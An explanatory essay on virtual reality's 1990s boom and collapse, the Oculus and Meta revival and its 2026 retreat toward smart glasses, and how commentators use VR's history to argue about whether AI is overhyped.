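# Virtual reality's 1990s boom and bust as an analogy for AI hype

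## The virtual reality boom and collapse of the 1990s

People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is overhyped often bring up virtual reality (VR). Companies, researchers and journalists promoted VR in the early 1990s as the next great computing technology, and by 1997 its best-known makers had failed. Some commentators expect AI to follow the same path, some say the predictions about VR were right but premature, and others think the two have too little in common to compare.

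VR is a computer-generated scene that surrounds the user and responds to movements of the head and body. Users usually see it through a headset, which older sources call a "head-mounted display". A VR system needs a display that fills much of the user's view, a tracker that measures the head's position and direction, and a computer fast enough to redraw the scene from each new viewpoint before the user notices a delay. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) uses a looser definition that includes home video games with 3D graphics as simple VR, which affects market figures.

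Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, built a working headset with his student Bob Sproull in 1968. It showed a wireframe scene from the wearer's viewpoint and was so heavy that it hung from the ceiling, according to VR/AR Wiki's *History of virtual reality*. The work stayed mostly in universities, NASA and the armed forces for well over a decade, and then the parts got cheaper. In 1985 Michael McGreevy of NASA noticed that a miniature television from Radio Shack had a liquid-crystal screen small enough for two to fit in a headset.

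### VPL Research

VPL Research, of Redwood City, California, was the first company to sell complete VR systems. Jaron Lanier, a video game designer, and Thomas Zimmerman, an engineer, founded it in the mid-1980s around a glove Zimmerman had invented. His prototype was a gardening glove with a hollow tube along each finger, a light at one end and a sensor at the other, so that less light got through as the finger bent, according to heise online's *How the video game crash in the 1980s gave rise to the first VR glasses*. VPL's commercial version, the DataGlove, used optical fibres and a magnetic tracker. The company added a headset, the EyePhone, and software that turned the wearer's movements into movements in a virtual scene.

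Very few people could afford any of this. In 1990 an EyePhone cost $9,400. ACM SIGGRAPH's *VPL Research Inc* lists a sharper model, the EyePhone HRX, among the company's new products for 1991. It cost $49,000, and the glove cost about $9,000. Estimates for a complete system, including computers, range from about $250,000 to $500,000. The higher figure comes from a front-page Wall Street Journal article of 23 January 1990, which McCrea (2016) transcribes in *When Virtual Reality was First the Next Big Thing*. VPL then had 16 employees. Dozens of companies in the United States, Japan and Europe had bought its devices, mostly to study what they might do with them, and Apple owned several gloves. VPL also sold a sensor-covered "data suit", but the sensors failed unless the suit fitted exactly, so some customers sent wearers to VPL's offices for a fitting.

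VPL's work led to only one mass-market product, the Power Glove, a $90 controller for Nintendo games that Mattel began selling in late 1989. Abrams/Gentile Entertainment, a New York toy design company, had licensed VPL's glove and spent $1.5 million developing it, then decided that it didn't work as well as promised and paid another team to finish the job. Mattel sold about 1.3 million Power Gloves, according to VRtifacts, an enthusiasts' history site. Players used the glove with an ordinary television, so its sales are little evidence of demand for VR, although they do suggest that the idea of VR appealed to people at $90.

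VPL launched new products in 1991, and the trade press was still covering its troubles in 1993, although heise online gives the widely repeated date of 1990 for its bankruptcy. Tech Monitor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that VPL had failed to repay about $1 million in loans from the venture capital arm of Thomson-CSF, a French defence electronics company. VPL had pledged about 20 patents and patent filings as security, and Thomson took the rights to them. Tech Monitor blamed poor management and disorganised research, and said VPL had run out of cash even though customers wanted its systems.

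VPL's president, Jean-Jacques Grimaud, disputed part of this story in a letter of 5 February 1993 to the newsletter *Virtual Reality Report*. Koopman (1993) copied the letter to an online forum in *VPL's new address*. Grimaud wrote that VPL was shipping products, had kept control of its patents and had just held a shareholders' meeting attended by Lanier and Thomson. The publisher's reporter wrote that Thomson had moved to take the patents and had fired most of the staff, including Lanier. Later events support the reporter's account of the patents. According to Sun Microsystems' *Key Messages for VPL announcement* (1998), the computer maker bought them in 1998 from Thomson and from Greenleaf Medical, a VPL licensee that had maintained them since 1992. VPL thus lost its patents around the end of 1992 but was still trading in early 1993. According to VRtifacts, the largest shareholder forced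 the company into bankruptcy later in 1993. The site gives no source for this, but it fits the press reports.

### What promoters promised

McGreevy told the Wall Street Journal that VR was far more important than the development of the personal computer. Lanier told John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who later co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that it was the biggest thing since the Moon landing. Barlow's essay of late 1989, *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*, is among the best records of the mood at the time. Barlow thought Lanier's comparison too modest and preferred one to Columbus. He expected VR to serve architects, chemists, surgeons and people with disabilities, and to become "the ultimate telephone".

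Some of the excitement about virtual reality rested on real work. At the University of North Carolina, future users of a new computer science building walked through a virtual model of it on a treadmill steered with handlebars. They found a badly placed wall in the lobby while it was still cheap to move. But Barlow also recorded trouble at Autodesk, a maker of drafting software. In September 1988, Autodesk's John Walker had proposed to deliver a "doorway into cyberspace" within 16 months to anyone with $15,000 and a personal computer. Barlow wrote that everyone who tried the prototype agreed it was something, but few agreed on what it was. By mid-November 1989, one full-time programmer remained on the project.

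The press also reported doubts about VR. James Clark, chairman of Silicon Graphics, whose computers drew the scenes in VPL's systems, told the Wall Street Journal that goggles and computer clothing were too constraining and would not be widely used. Clark stood to gain from a VR boom, which makes his remark more credible than most criticism from a neighbouring industry.

John Latta, president of the research firm 4th Wave, predicted in Time that the non-military VR industry, then worth $110 million, would grow nearly fivefold by 1997. In the same article, Christopher Gentile of Abrams/Gentile, which was by then developing a home VR system, predicted virtual game shows by 1996. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that some people were hyping VR entertainment as a future billion-dollar industry. In the spring of 1996, the research firm Ovum was advertising a report on business uses of VR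 at £1,195 a copy in Europe (duPont, 1996). Ovum expected that market to reach $1 billion by 2001, Tech Monitor reported.

It is hard to say whether these forecasts failed, because estimates of the market's size defined it differently. Flight International cited a 1997 study by another research firm, CyberEdge, that valued the market at about $480 million and expected it to reach $1 billion in 1998. That is not far from Latta's number, but CyberEdge counted visual simulation as well as VR. Computer Graphics World (2000) valued the industry at $24 billion, but it included every use of interactive 3D graphics, from chat rooms to military simulators. Almost any forecast of growth would be correct under a definition that wide. Gentile's prediction is easier to judge, since virtual game shows had not become a home pastime by 1996.

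### Virtuality

Most people who tried VR in the 1990s paid a few pounds or dollars to use it in an arcade or shopping centre. The leading maker of these machines was a British company, W Industries, later renamed Virtuality. Jonathan Waldern, who had researched 3D graphics for a doctorate at Loughborough University, founded it in Leicester with three colleagues in October 1987. The company did not originally plan to make games. Richard Holmes, one of the founders, told Packwood in *The Making of Virtuality* that games were the only large market for a system the company could mass-produce.

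Much of the engineering went into cutting costs. Suppliers of head trackers were used to selling to the military for around £10,000. Virtuality found an American alternative for about £1,000, but it worked only within about two feet of its transmitter, so the company designed a sit-down machine with the transmitter in a roll bar close to the player's head. Virtuality showed a stand-up prototype in London in November 1990 and launched the sit-down version commercially in May 1991. The first machines had a resolution of 276 by 372 pixels, a frame rate of about 20 frames a second and a field of view of 65 degrees, according to heise online's *Virtual reality in the 90s*.

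By November 1993 Virtuality had sold 390 systems at up to £32,000 each, most of them to the United States and Japan. In *The Hunter Davies Interview* (Davies, 1993), Waldern said its nearest rival had sold 25. He promised headsets no bigger than a pair of spectacles within two more generations, and a revolution in brain surgery. Davies, who had just played the company's best-known game, *Dactyl Nightmare*, found the helmet annoying and the game boring.

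Investors were keener. In October 1993 Virtuality placed shares on the London stock exchange at 170p, which valued the company at £44.4 million, and IBM and Motorola both reserved small stakes, Tech Monitor reported. Before trading began, The Independent's *City File* (1993) noted that the company was forecasting a loss of up to £400,000 for the half-year. The shares still reached 315p on the first day. They then settled between 270p and 290p, which made Virtuality worth about £75 million, based on figures in *Virtuality Goes Public* (Jacobson, 1993).

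Virtuality released a new series of machines in 1994 with sharper screens (800 by 600 pixels) and lower hardware costs, but home consoles were drawing players away from arcades. The company also built a headset for Atari's Jaguar console. The prototype's low resolution and frequent disconnections caused considerable motion sickness, and the project ended when Atari left the console business. Twentyman, writing for *Computer Business Review* in mid-1997, reported that the cheapest VR arcade machine cost about three times as much as an ordinary one, that Virtuality had overestimated demand, and that unsold stock sat in its warehouses. Philips ordered 100,000 home headsets in early 1997, but the order came too late to help. That February, Virtuality called in administrators, who take over insolvent companies under British law.

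### Headsets for the home

Sega announced a $200 headset for its Genesis console in 1991, showed a prototype at a trade fair in 1993 and cancelled it, probably in 1994 (summaries in VRtifacts' *VR Companies* give both 1993 and 1994). Sega said publicly that the effect was so convincing that players might hurt themselves, but the Stanford Research Institute had evaluated the headset and warned of headaches, dizziness and nausea, especially in children.

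Nintendo released the Virtual Boy in Japan in July 1995 and in North America that August, at $179.99. Players leaned into an eyepiece on a table stand and saw stereoscopic images in red and black. The device did not track head movement, so it hardly meets the definition of VR, although it appears in nearly every list of VR failures. Nintendo sold about 770,000 units and withdrew it from North America in 1996.

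Smaller firms also tried to sell headsets. The table compares the Virtual Boy with four headsets whose prices and specifications come from heise online's *VR glasses from the 90s and 2000s*.

| Product | Year | Price | Display | Head tracking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StuntMaster (VictorMaxx) | 1993 | $219 | One screen, about 160 × 120 pixels, no 3D | Left and right only, through a rod on the side | Soon left the market |
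| CyberMaxx (VictorMaxx) | 1994 | $699 | 505 × 230 per eye | Yes, mainly to steer the camera or mouse pointer | Maker disappeared soon after a 1995 revision |
| Virtual Boy (Nintendo) | 1995 | $179.99 | Stereoscopic, red only | None | About 770,000 sold |
| i-glasses (Virtual i-O) | 1995 | $499 | 640 × 480 per eye | PC version only | Maker bankrupt in 1997 |
| VFX1 (Forte) | 1995 | $695 | 263 × 230 per eye | Rotation on three axes | Another firm took over the technology in 1997 |

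The i-glasses had good reviews and brought in about $5 million in 1995. About a quarter of sales went to dentists, who used them to distract patients.

### Why the market collapsed

Poor graphics are the most familiar explanation, and the reported specifications support it. According to heise online, the EyePhone showed 320 by 240 pixels per eye and five or six pictures a second, when television showed 30. The Wall Street Journal had reported 15 to 30 updates a second for VPL's equipment, so the speed probably varied with the scene and the computer. Even so, an Apple engineer who tried a comparable NASA system found the movement slow and the images cartoonlike.

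Many people also feel ill in VR when the picture lags behind their head movements, because the motion they see doesn't match the motion their inner ear senses. Fred Brooks, who ran a leading VR laboratory at the University of North Carolina, described a mild case in Bye's *VR Pioneers Fred Brooks & Henry Fuchs on the History of VR*. In 1992 Brooks and his wife, Nancy, inspected a virtual model of their planned new kitchen. They found that two hanging cabinets spoiled the feeling of the room, which Brooks thought drawings could not have shown them. After about 15 minutes Nancy asked to be let out, which Brooks put down partly to low blood sugar and partly to lag. Gary Bishop, a student in the same department, had already concluded in the 1980s that a tracker should take about a thousand readings a second.

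Faster chips and better screens would eventually ease both problems and lower the price, but they would not give people a reason to put the headset on. The makers of the VFX1 advertised support for more than 100 games, but only a handful showed stereoscopic 3D. In arcades, an expensive machine that entertained one person at a time also had to earn enough to justify using floor space that could go to cheaper machines.

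The companies also made mistakes. VPL borrowed against its patents and ran out of money with customers waiting. Virtuality misjudged demand and lost heavily on the Atari venture. Different managers might have avoided these mistakes, so neither bankruptcy is clear evidence about the technology. But bad management at these two firms cannot explain why Britain's two other listed VR firms, Division and Superscape, were also losing money. Both had avoided arcades and sold software to businesses. Superscape lost £3.1 million in six months and cut its staff from 101 to 61 in the spring of 1997.

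Lanier later published an explanation of his own, in the form of a joke countdown. Lanier, in *The Top Eleven Reasons VR has not yet become commonplace*, lists:

- premature software standards from companies hoping to own the field
- slow computers
- the cost of data to fill virtual worlds
- "charlatans" selling bad VR in malls at a dollar a minute
- inadequate screens and optics
- insurers' fear of accidents
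- the sharpness of human senses, which makes so-so equipment unacceptable
- expectations too high to meet
- basic ideas that still needed work, such as a general way to convey touch
- no clear place for VR in people's homes and working days
- the fact that only one person at a time can fully enjoy it

Only three or four of these are hardware problems that the computer industry was going to solve anyway. Visitors to Autodesk had already asked in 1989 where VR fits into people's lives.

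The collapse hit the consumer trade and the firms that depended on it, while laboratories and industrial users carried on. Lanier calls VR a great success in industry and says that nobody can buy a car designed without it. He had reason to want that to be true, and the claim about cars is surely too strong, but the National Research Council also described VR in 1999 as changing military training and medicine, and listed fully digital design of new cars among its uses. The hype even helped researchers. Henry Fuchs, Brooks's colleague, recalled that in the 1980s he had to explain the idea from scratch to each potential funder, but by 1991 or 1992 the Pentagon's research agency already understood what he was proposing.

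### The hype cycle

In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew a curve to describe how expectations of a new technology rise and fall. Gartner calls it the hype cycle, and it has five stages:

1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Publicity runs ahead of what the products can do.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Early promises fail, and interest and investment fall.
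4. **Slope of enlightenment.** The remaining suppliers and users work out what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology settles into ordinary use.

Gartner's first chart, from the same year, placed VR past the peak and heading towards the trough. VPL was already gone and Sega had dropped its headset, but Virtuality did not collapse until two years later.

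## The revivals since Oculus and what became of them

Professionals kept using VR after the consumer market collapsed in 1997. They could afford the equipment and had specific uses for it. Virtuality had also tried to reach these customers. In 1994 it worked with IBM to develop Project Elysium, a workstation for architecture, medical training and education that cost up to $47,000, according to heise online.

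Virtual reality has a well-documented use in medicine. From the late 1990s, the University of Washington psychologists Hunter Hoffman and David Patterson gave burn patients headsets to wear while nurses cleaned their wounds. In their best-known program, SnowWorld, patients threw snowballs in an icy canyon and generally reported less pain than with drugs alone. The treatment works by distraction, so it doesn't need lifelike graphics. Patients also don't have to buy a headset or find room for one at home.

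### From Oculus to the Quest

Smartphones made the consumer revival possible. A headset needs small, sharp screens and sensors that track how the head is turning. VR firms in the 1990s bought these parts in small numbers at high prices, but phone makers later ordered them by the hundred million, and they became cheap. Meanwhile, demand for computer games had made graphics chips cheap too.

Palmer Luckey, a 19-year-old Californian, combined these parts in a headset called the Oculus Rift. Its simple lenses spread the picture across a wide field of view but distorted it, so the graphics chip bent each image the opposite way to compensate. Luckey's company, Oculus, shipped the first developer kits in 2013. They could read their motion sensors 1,000 times a second, about the rate Gary Bishop had called for in the 1980s.

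Wählisch (2026), in *The Metaverse is Dead. Long Live the Hype*, dates the revival from 2012, when the Oculus Rift raised $2.4 million on Kickstarter. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. Jenkins (2019), in *The fall and rise of VR*, gives the price as $3 billion, probably because that figure includes later payments to staff. Blake Harris, who wrote a history of Oculus, told Jenkins that Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to have its own platform because its apps depended on devices and software controlled by Apple, Google and Microsoft. Facebook therefore had a good reason to want VR to succeed, though its need for a platform gave consumers no reason to buy a headset.

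Three major headsets reached consumers in 2016: the Rift at $599, HTC's Vive at $799 and Sony's PlayStation VR at $399. The first two also needed a powerful PC. The research firm SuperData, cited by Jenkins, estimated that venture capitalists put $857 million into VR start-ups that year. By 2018 the annual figure had fallen to $280 million.

Sales were disappointing. SuperData estimated that Oculus shipped 354,000 Rifts in 2018, while Sony sold more than 17 million PlayStation 4 consoles. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Rift was a two-year-old PC accessory and the figure leaves out the cheaper Oculus Go and other companies' headsets. But other firms were giving up on consumer VR. The cinema company IMAX closed its VR arcades after two years. The Icelandic developer CCP Games stopped new VR projects in 2017 and laid off 100 people. Jaunt, which made VR films and had raised more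 than $100 million, moved to augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images to the user's view of the real world. Facebook closed its own VR film studio in 2017, even though one of its films had won an Emmy.

Businesses found more uses for the new headsets. By mid-2019 about 1,500 managers of Verizon phone shops had gone through simulated armed robberies in VR, and 95% of those surveyed said they better understood what to consider in a real one. The survey measured their opinion of the training, not how they would behave in a robbery. Strivr, which made the simulation, had also sent 17,000 headsets to Walmart shops for staff training, though its chief executive told Jenkins that he didn't own a headset at home.

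The Oculus Quest, released in May 2019 at $399, removed the need for a PC and cables. The Quest 2 followed in October 2020 at $299 and came closer to mass-market success than any earlier VR headset. UploadVR reported that revenue at Facebook's VR and AR division, later named Reality Labs, roughly doubled in 2020 and again in 2021, and that the Quest 2 sold strongly over the 2021 holidays.

### Meta's spending on the metaverse

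In October 2021 Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a promised network of lasting, shared virtual worlds for work, play and trade. Meta also began reporting Reality Labs' results separately, with figures going back to 2019. The table combines these figures with later results from Meta (2024), Meta (2026) and Meta (2026), and third-quarter 2026 figures from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

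| Year | Reality Labs revenue ($ billion) | Reality Labs operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2026, January to September | 1.3 | 12.8 |

These losses add up to about $101 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the total near $88 billion at mid-year, but its count seems to start in late 2020.

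VR accounts for only part of these losses. Reality Labs also develops AR devices and smart glasses, and Engadget's *Meta reconfirms its commitment to the metaverse* (2022) reported that half of the division's planned spending for 2023 would go to AR. The losses also include research on products that Meta had not yet released. Even so, revenue has never passed its 2021 level, while annual losses have almost doubled since then.

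Horizon Worlds, Meta's social virtual world, opened to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021. Meta had hoped for 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000.

Apple entered the market in February 2024 with the Vision Pro, a $3,499 headset that can show either a virtual scene or digital images over a view of the user's surroundings. Apple has not published sales figures, but analysts estimated first-year sales at well under a million units.

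By 2023 the hardware was far better than anything on sale in the 1990s. Meta lists the resolution of the Quest 3, released that year at $499, as 2,064 by 2,208 pixels per eye, about 44 times as many pixels as in Virtuality's 1990 arcade machine. The field of view grew from 65 degrees to 110. The screen can refresh up to 120 times a second, compared with about 20 frames a second from Virtuality's computer, though the real gain is often smaller because a game may draw fewer frames than the screen can show. The price also fell, from as much as £32,000 for an arcade system to about that of a games console.

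Use of VR grew, but not nearly in proportion to the improvements in graphics, tracking and price, which suggests that other things were also holding it back. The Quest 3 still weighs about half a kilogram, and VR still makes some people feel ill. Jacob Mullins, an early investor in the field, told Jenkins that a headset cuts its wearer off from the real world, a problem that sharper screens can't solve.

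### The turn to smart glasses

Meta began cutting back its VR business in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company's Reality Labs Division* (2026) reported that the company was moving money from some VR products into wearable AI devices. Meta closed several of its VR game studios, including Sanzaru Games, Twisted Pixel and Armature Studio, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reallocates Reality Labs Spend to AI Glasses, Trims VR Investment*. In May Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs across the company, but it didn't report in its results how many were in VR.

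On Meta's January 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg said most of Reality Labs' investment would go to glasses and wearables (*Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He wanted Horizon, the company's virtual world, to become a "massive success on mobile", which meant building it mainly for phones.

Meta's smart glasses look ordinary but contain cameras, speakers and an AI assistant. They are not VR because they don't surround the wearer with a virtual scene. Zuckerberg said their sales more than tripled in 2025. Total revenue at Reality Labs, the Meta division that sells both the glasses and Quest headsets, rose only 3% that year, which suggests headset revenue fell. Meta doesn't publish unit sales, but Output Lag reported that the company blamed lower Quest sales for a 6% fall in the division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

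Meta is still developing VR hardware and plans to release its VR Glasses in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. They weigh about 100 grams because a separate unit, connected by a cable, does the computing. They address the weight problem of earlier headsets but will cost more than twice the Quest 3's launch price. Meta has not announced a new Quest, and it expects Reality Labs' losses to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027.

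### Whether AI displaced the metaverse

For the first three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Meta's accounts don't support the common explanation that the metaverse declined because ChatGPT drew away its money and talent. In December 2022 Meta (2022) defended its plan to put about 20% of its investment into Reality Labs. Two months later Zuckerberg told investors that the company's priorities had not changed (Fortune, 2023). Reality Labs' losses then rose every year until 2025, and at the start of that year Meta (2025) still planned to hire technical staff for both Reality Labs and generative AI.

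Reality Labs' total losses don't show whether spending moved from VR to glasses, but the published shares allow a rough estimate. The division cost about $18 billion to run in 2023. If half went to AR as planned, at most $9 billion was left for VR and virtual worlds. Particle.news, citing a Meta filing, puts the later share for VR and Horizon at about 30%, which would be about $6 billion of the $20–21 billion in costs expected for 2026. VR spending therefore seems to have fallen by up to a third. Meta announced the main cuts more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

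By 2026 AI was clearly part of the reason Meta was cutting back on VR. In October Zuckerberg said the company would slow its VR investment "to focus on delivering personal super intelligence first", according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. But Quest sales were falling anyway, and he was speaking to investors, who would probably rather hear about a new priority than a product that sold badly. Meta also didn't need VR's budget to pay for AI, since in July it expected capital expenditure of $130–145 billion for the year, many times what it could save by cutting VR.

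Microsoft moved sooner. In January 2023 it announced the closure of AltspaceVR, its social VR service, within days of announcing a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The timing fits the story that AI displaced VR, but it doesn't prove that one decision caused the other. Venture capitalists had already cut their VR funding by two-thirds between 2016 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

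### How the forecasts turned out

In 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users, well over a billion people, would have a presence in a virtual world by the end of 2011. The best-known virtual world at the time was Second Life, where people meet through animated figures called avatars and trade digital goods, usually on an ordinary screen. Wählisch notes that its operator reported about 750,000 monthly users in 2023. That figure covers only one virtual world and comes from well after 2011, but the difference from Gartner's forecast is too large for other services to explain. Gartner was wrong about the scale, although Second Life kept a community and a working economy for 20 years.

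Zuckerberg was more cautious, telling investors in 2018 that he had originally expected VR to take ten years to become a mainstream platform. Counting from the Oculus purchase, that period ended in 2024, when Reality Labs brought in 1.3% of Meta's revenue. The forecast failed on any ordinary meaning of "mainstream". He gave no date for his better-known goal of a billion people using Oculus headsets, so nobody can judge whether he missed it.

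China's government also set targets in 2022. It aimed to sell more than 25 million VR devices and build an industry worth more than 350 billion yuan by 2026. The year is not quite over, so it is too early for a final verdict. The sales target looks very ambitious, at about 70 times the Rift's worldwide shipments in 2018, and falling Quest sales suggest that global demand has not helped. The industry value target will be harder to judge because it depends on which products and services officials count as VR.

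## What commentators conclude about AI from VR's record

Commentators who compare AI with VR mostly agree about what happened to VR but disagree about why, so they expect different things from AI.

### AI as the next oversold technology

In *Big tech is in for a big correction* (ITWeb, 2025), a South African columnist counts at least four VR comebacks since the early 1990s. The columnist sees both VR spending and AI mania as symptoms of the largest technology companies having run out of ideas. If that is right, these companies would have promoted something as the future whether or not anything deserved it.

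*Remember the Metaverse?*, an October 2026 post on the US political news site Talking Points Memo, gives an economic reason for this. The writer argues that for three decades too much capital has chased too few productive investments. By the mid-2010s the big technology platforms were growing more slowly and badly wanted to restore their earlier growth. They tried cryptocurrency and the metaverse before AI. The post compares McKinsey's 2022 prediction that the metaverse could grow to $5 trillion by 2030 with a Bain estimate of $6 trillion for AI by 2031. McKinsey was forecasting what the metaverse might be worth, while Bain was calculating how much AI must grow to keep up with the investment in it. The writer also denies that AI is like the metaverse, and says AI is already producing real value in parts of the economy. The post therefore supports a claim about investors' eagerness for growth,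 but not a prediction that AI will fail.

Jenson (2025), in *Hype is a Business Tool*, lists VR with quadraphonic stereo, 3D printing, 3D television and cryptocurrency. Scott Jenson is a designer who worked on early mobile phones at Symbian and later managed a design group at Google. He argues that start-ups live on investors' money, know it will run out, and exaggerate to raise as much as they can before it does. He interprets warnings that most jobs will disappear as this kind of exaggeration. He doesn't show what the people giving the warnings believe, and a sincere forecaster with a product to sell would sound much the same.

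Jenson's main example is the massive open online course, or MOOC, which took off around 2011. He says one forecast was that only ten American colleges would be left in 50 years. That date is still decades away, but very few students finished the courses, and the business shrank to training certificates.

Wählisch explains how promoters avoid answering for earlier promises. The field has gone from "virtual reality" to "virtual worlds" to "the metaverse", and is now splitting into "spatial computing", "digital twins" and other labels. With each new name, organisations can keep their staff, investments and ambitions and ask for fresh support without anyone checking the old promises. Governments have joined in too, and Wählisch cites an OECD review that found 53 policies on immersive technology in 23 countries and the European Union, about 70% of them introduced since 2020. His evidence comes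 from immersive computing. He compares the useful vagueness of the term "metaverse" with that of "AI", but he doesn't use the comparison to forecast what will happen to AI.

*Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (Sun-ha Hong, 2026), from the same series on hype, applies the argument directly to AI. Hong argues that promoters build new promises out of expectations left over from old failures. Hong's examples include South Korean universities that spent seven-figure sums on metaverse campuses with only hundreds of daily users. Hong also cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that machines would completely outperform radiologists within five years. Hong says such predictions have the most influence when people make them, and most people have forgotten them by the due date.

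Another of Hong's examples is less convincing. Hong sees Meta's smart glasses as recycling the promise of Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in 2015. Hong points out a public backlash against Meta's glasses, but Meta reports fast-growing sales, so people are evidently willing to buy a product that recycles an old promise.

None of these writers sets the whole argument out formally, but together it comes to something like this:

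1. Technology companies and investors need a next big product, and they call each candidate inevitable before they know whether people want it.
2. They did this with VR several times, and each time it fell far short.
3. They are doing the same with AI.
4. So AI will probably fall short too.

The premises need some qualification, because Meta and Microsoft have promoted both technologies but OpenAI and Anthropic never sold headsets. The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. If promoters praise every technology in the same terms, their praise is not evidence that any particular one will succeed or fail.

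Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, hearing the hype multiplies a technology's odds of success by the probability of such hype if the technology will succeed, divided by the probability of such hype if it will fail. If promoters hype everything, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An argument that AI will probably fall short also needs the premise that most heavily promoted technologies do.

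Jenson comes close to adding this when he says that nearly every innovation crashes after its first peak and that few go on to pass that peak, as mobile phones did. But a list of well-remembered flops can't show how rare such successes are, and Jenson himself says that AI language models aren't doomed. The argument is much stronger against the claim that AI's success is inevitable, because one failed technology that promoters had called inevitable is enough to show that the label doesn't guarantee success.

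### VR as late rather than wrong

George Papagiannakis, a professor at the University of Crete, denies that VR ever had a winter. In *I was inside the VR winter. There wasn't one* (2026), he says that charts of the field's ups and downs track headlines, funding and product launches but miss the underlying technology. He is also the founder and chief executive of ORamaVR, a medical VR company, so he has a financial interest in a revival.

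In 2002, near the bottom of the supposed winter, Papagiannakis was working in a Geneva laboratory. One of its projects placed life-size virtual characters among the ruins of Pompeii, viewed through a home-built headset. Another used VR to train people to make decisions in medical emergencies. He accepts that funding shrank in those years but says graphics, tracking and displays never stopped improving. He gives few measurements, though the difference between Virtuality's machines and the Quest 3 supports his claim. He also cites clinical research, including a 2023 study in which skills from VR training carried over to hip replacement surgery. His reference list includes a note to verify that study's title and journal, so the citation is weak support as it stands.

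Papagiannakis thinks generative AI will now help VR take off. No studio can afford to make by hand all the millions of scenes, characters and conversations that a large virtual world needs, but AI can produce them cheaply. He expects medicine to benefit early, because researchers there already see their central technical problem as checking that a simulation reproduces a procedure correctly.

Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who drew the hype cycle, gave a more general reason for patience in a Slate article that the NZ Herald republished. She said VR's fall and possible return was typical of technologies. Publicity builds in months but a good product can take decades, so the press and the public lose patience while engineers keep working. Her book on the subject gives e-commerce and customer loyalty cards as examples. Fenn couldn't say whether the new headsets of the time were heading for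 ordinary use or starting a second hype cycle.

Here is the argument with its unstated premise added:

1. VR kept improving through every slump in publicity and funding.
2. Technologies that caught on usually went through a slump first.
3. A technology that keeps improving will find a mass market once it is good and cheap enough.
4. So VR was late rather than wrong, and a slump in AI would not show that AI had failed.

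The premise about a mass market is the weak one, because VR use has grown far less than the hardware has improved. Hospitals' purchases of surgical simulators also do not show what households want. Papagiannakis partly concedes this in a separate timeline, where he writes that the headsets of 2016 missed every analyst's sales forecast and showed that VR lacked an application people would buy a headset to use.

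Fenn's evidence doesn't show how likely a technology in a slump is to succeed. The article describes the early history of technologies that "caught on", and most of them may well have had a slump, but the odds also depend on how many other technologies slumped and never recovered. Fenn adds that an idea usually survives if it "truly holds promise", but people often find out which ideas held promise only by seeing which survived.

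The argument is stronger when applied to AI's capabilities. *AI / VR* (Papagiannakis, 2026) describes an earlier bust in AI. After companies lost interest in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, the field was out of the headlines from roughly 1993 to 2011. Researchers kept making progress under names such as "machine learning" and "data mining", and that work led to today's systems. A collapse in AI share prices would therefore be poor evidence that the technology had stopped improving.

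A forecast that gives a date can be wrong even if what it predicts happens later. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They couldn't by 1985, and AI's progress since then doesn't make his forecast correct.

### Demand as the difference

David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, has a better claim than most to have foreseen the metaverse's failure. In 2021 he wrote a Wired article called "Virtual Reality is the Rich, White Kid of Tech", meaning that people always judged VR on its potential and never on its results. Zuckerberg had just said that people would come to see Facebook as a metaverse company within about five years. Karpf replied that the main obstacle was now a lack of demand.

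Karpf uses the term "Field of Dreams Fallacy" for the assumption that if a company builds something impressive enough, people will come and use it. The name comes from the 1989 film in which a farmer builds a baseball field and players appear. Karpf went through the proposed uses and argued that swinging a virtual sword soon gets tiring, that people who had spent the pandemic on video calls didn't want those calls to take up more of their attention, and that a virtual visit to the Grand Canyon is no substitute for a holiday. He expected headsets to be better and cheaper by 2026, but couldn't see what else people would use them for. Rony Abovitz, founder of the headset maker Magic Leap, bet him a dinner that the metaverse would arrive within five years.

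When Meta cut back in 2026, many people in Karpf's social media feed said that AI was just like the metaverse. He agreed that the metaverse shows that no digital future is inevitable, but called the wider analogy "interesting-but-inexact" because people tried the metaverse and left, whereas they use chatbots heavily and some are becoming addicted. He thinks AI's main problems are that its finances don't add up, its products work less well than their promoters claim, and it is damaging public goods such as the web. He describes most of these problems as forms of over-reliance, by users who let their skills decline and by companies that spend too much and put AI where it doesn't belong.

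His reasoning is short:

1. VR failed mainly because few people wanted to keep using it.
2. Many people do want to keep using AI.
3. So VR's failure says little about whether AI will fail, and critics should judge AI on its own problems.

VR's failure may have had more than one cause. Karpf wrote in 2021 that the technical problems were basically solved and the headsets lightweight, but headsets are still heavy and make some people ill. Perhaps people would want VR if it were more comfortable. Meta's much lighter VR Glasses will partly test this, although weak sales could also be due to their high price.

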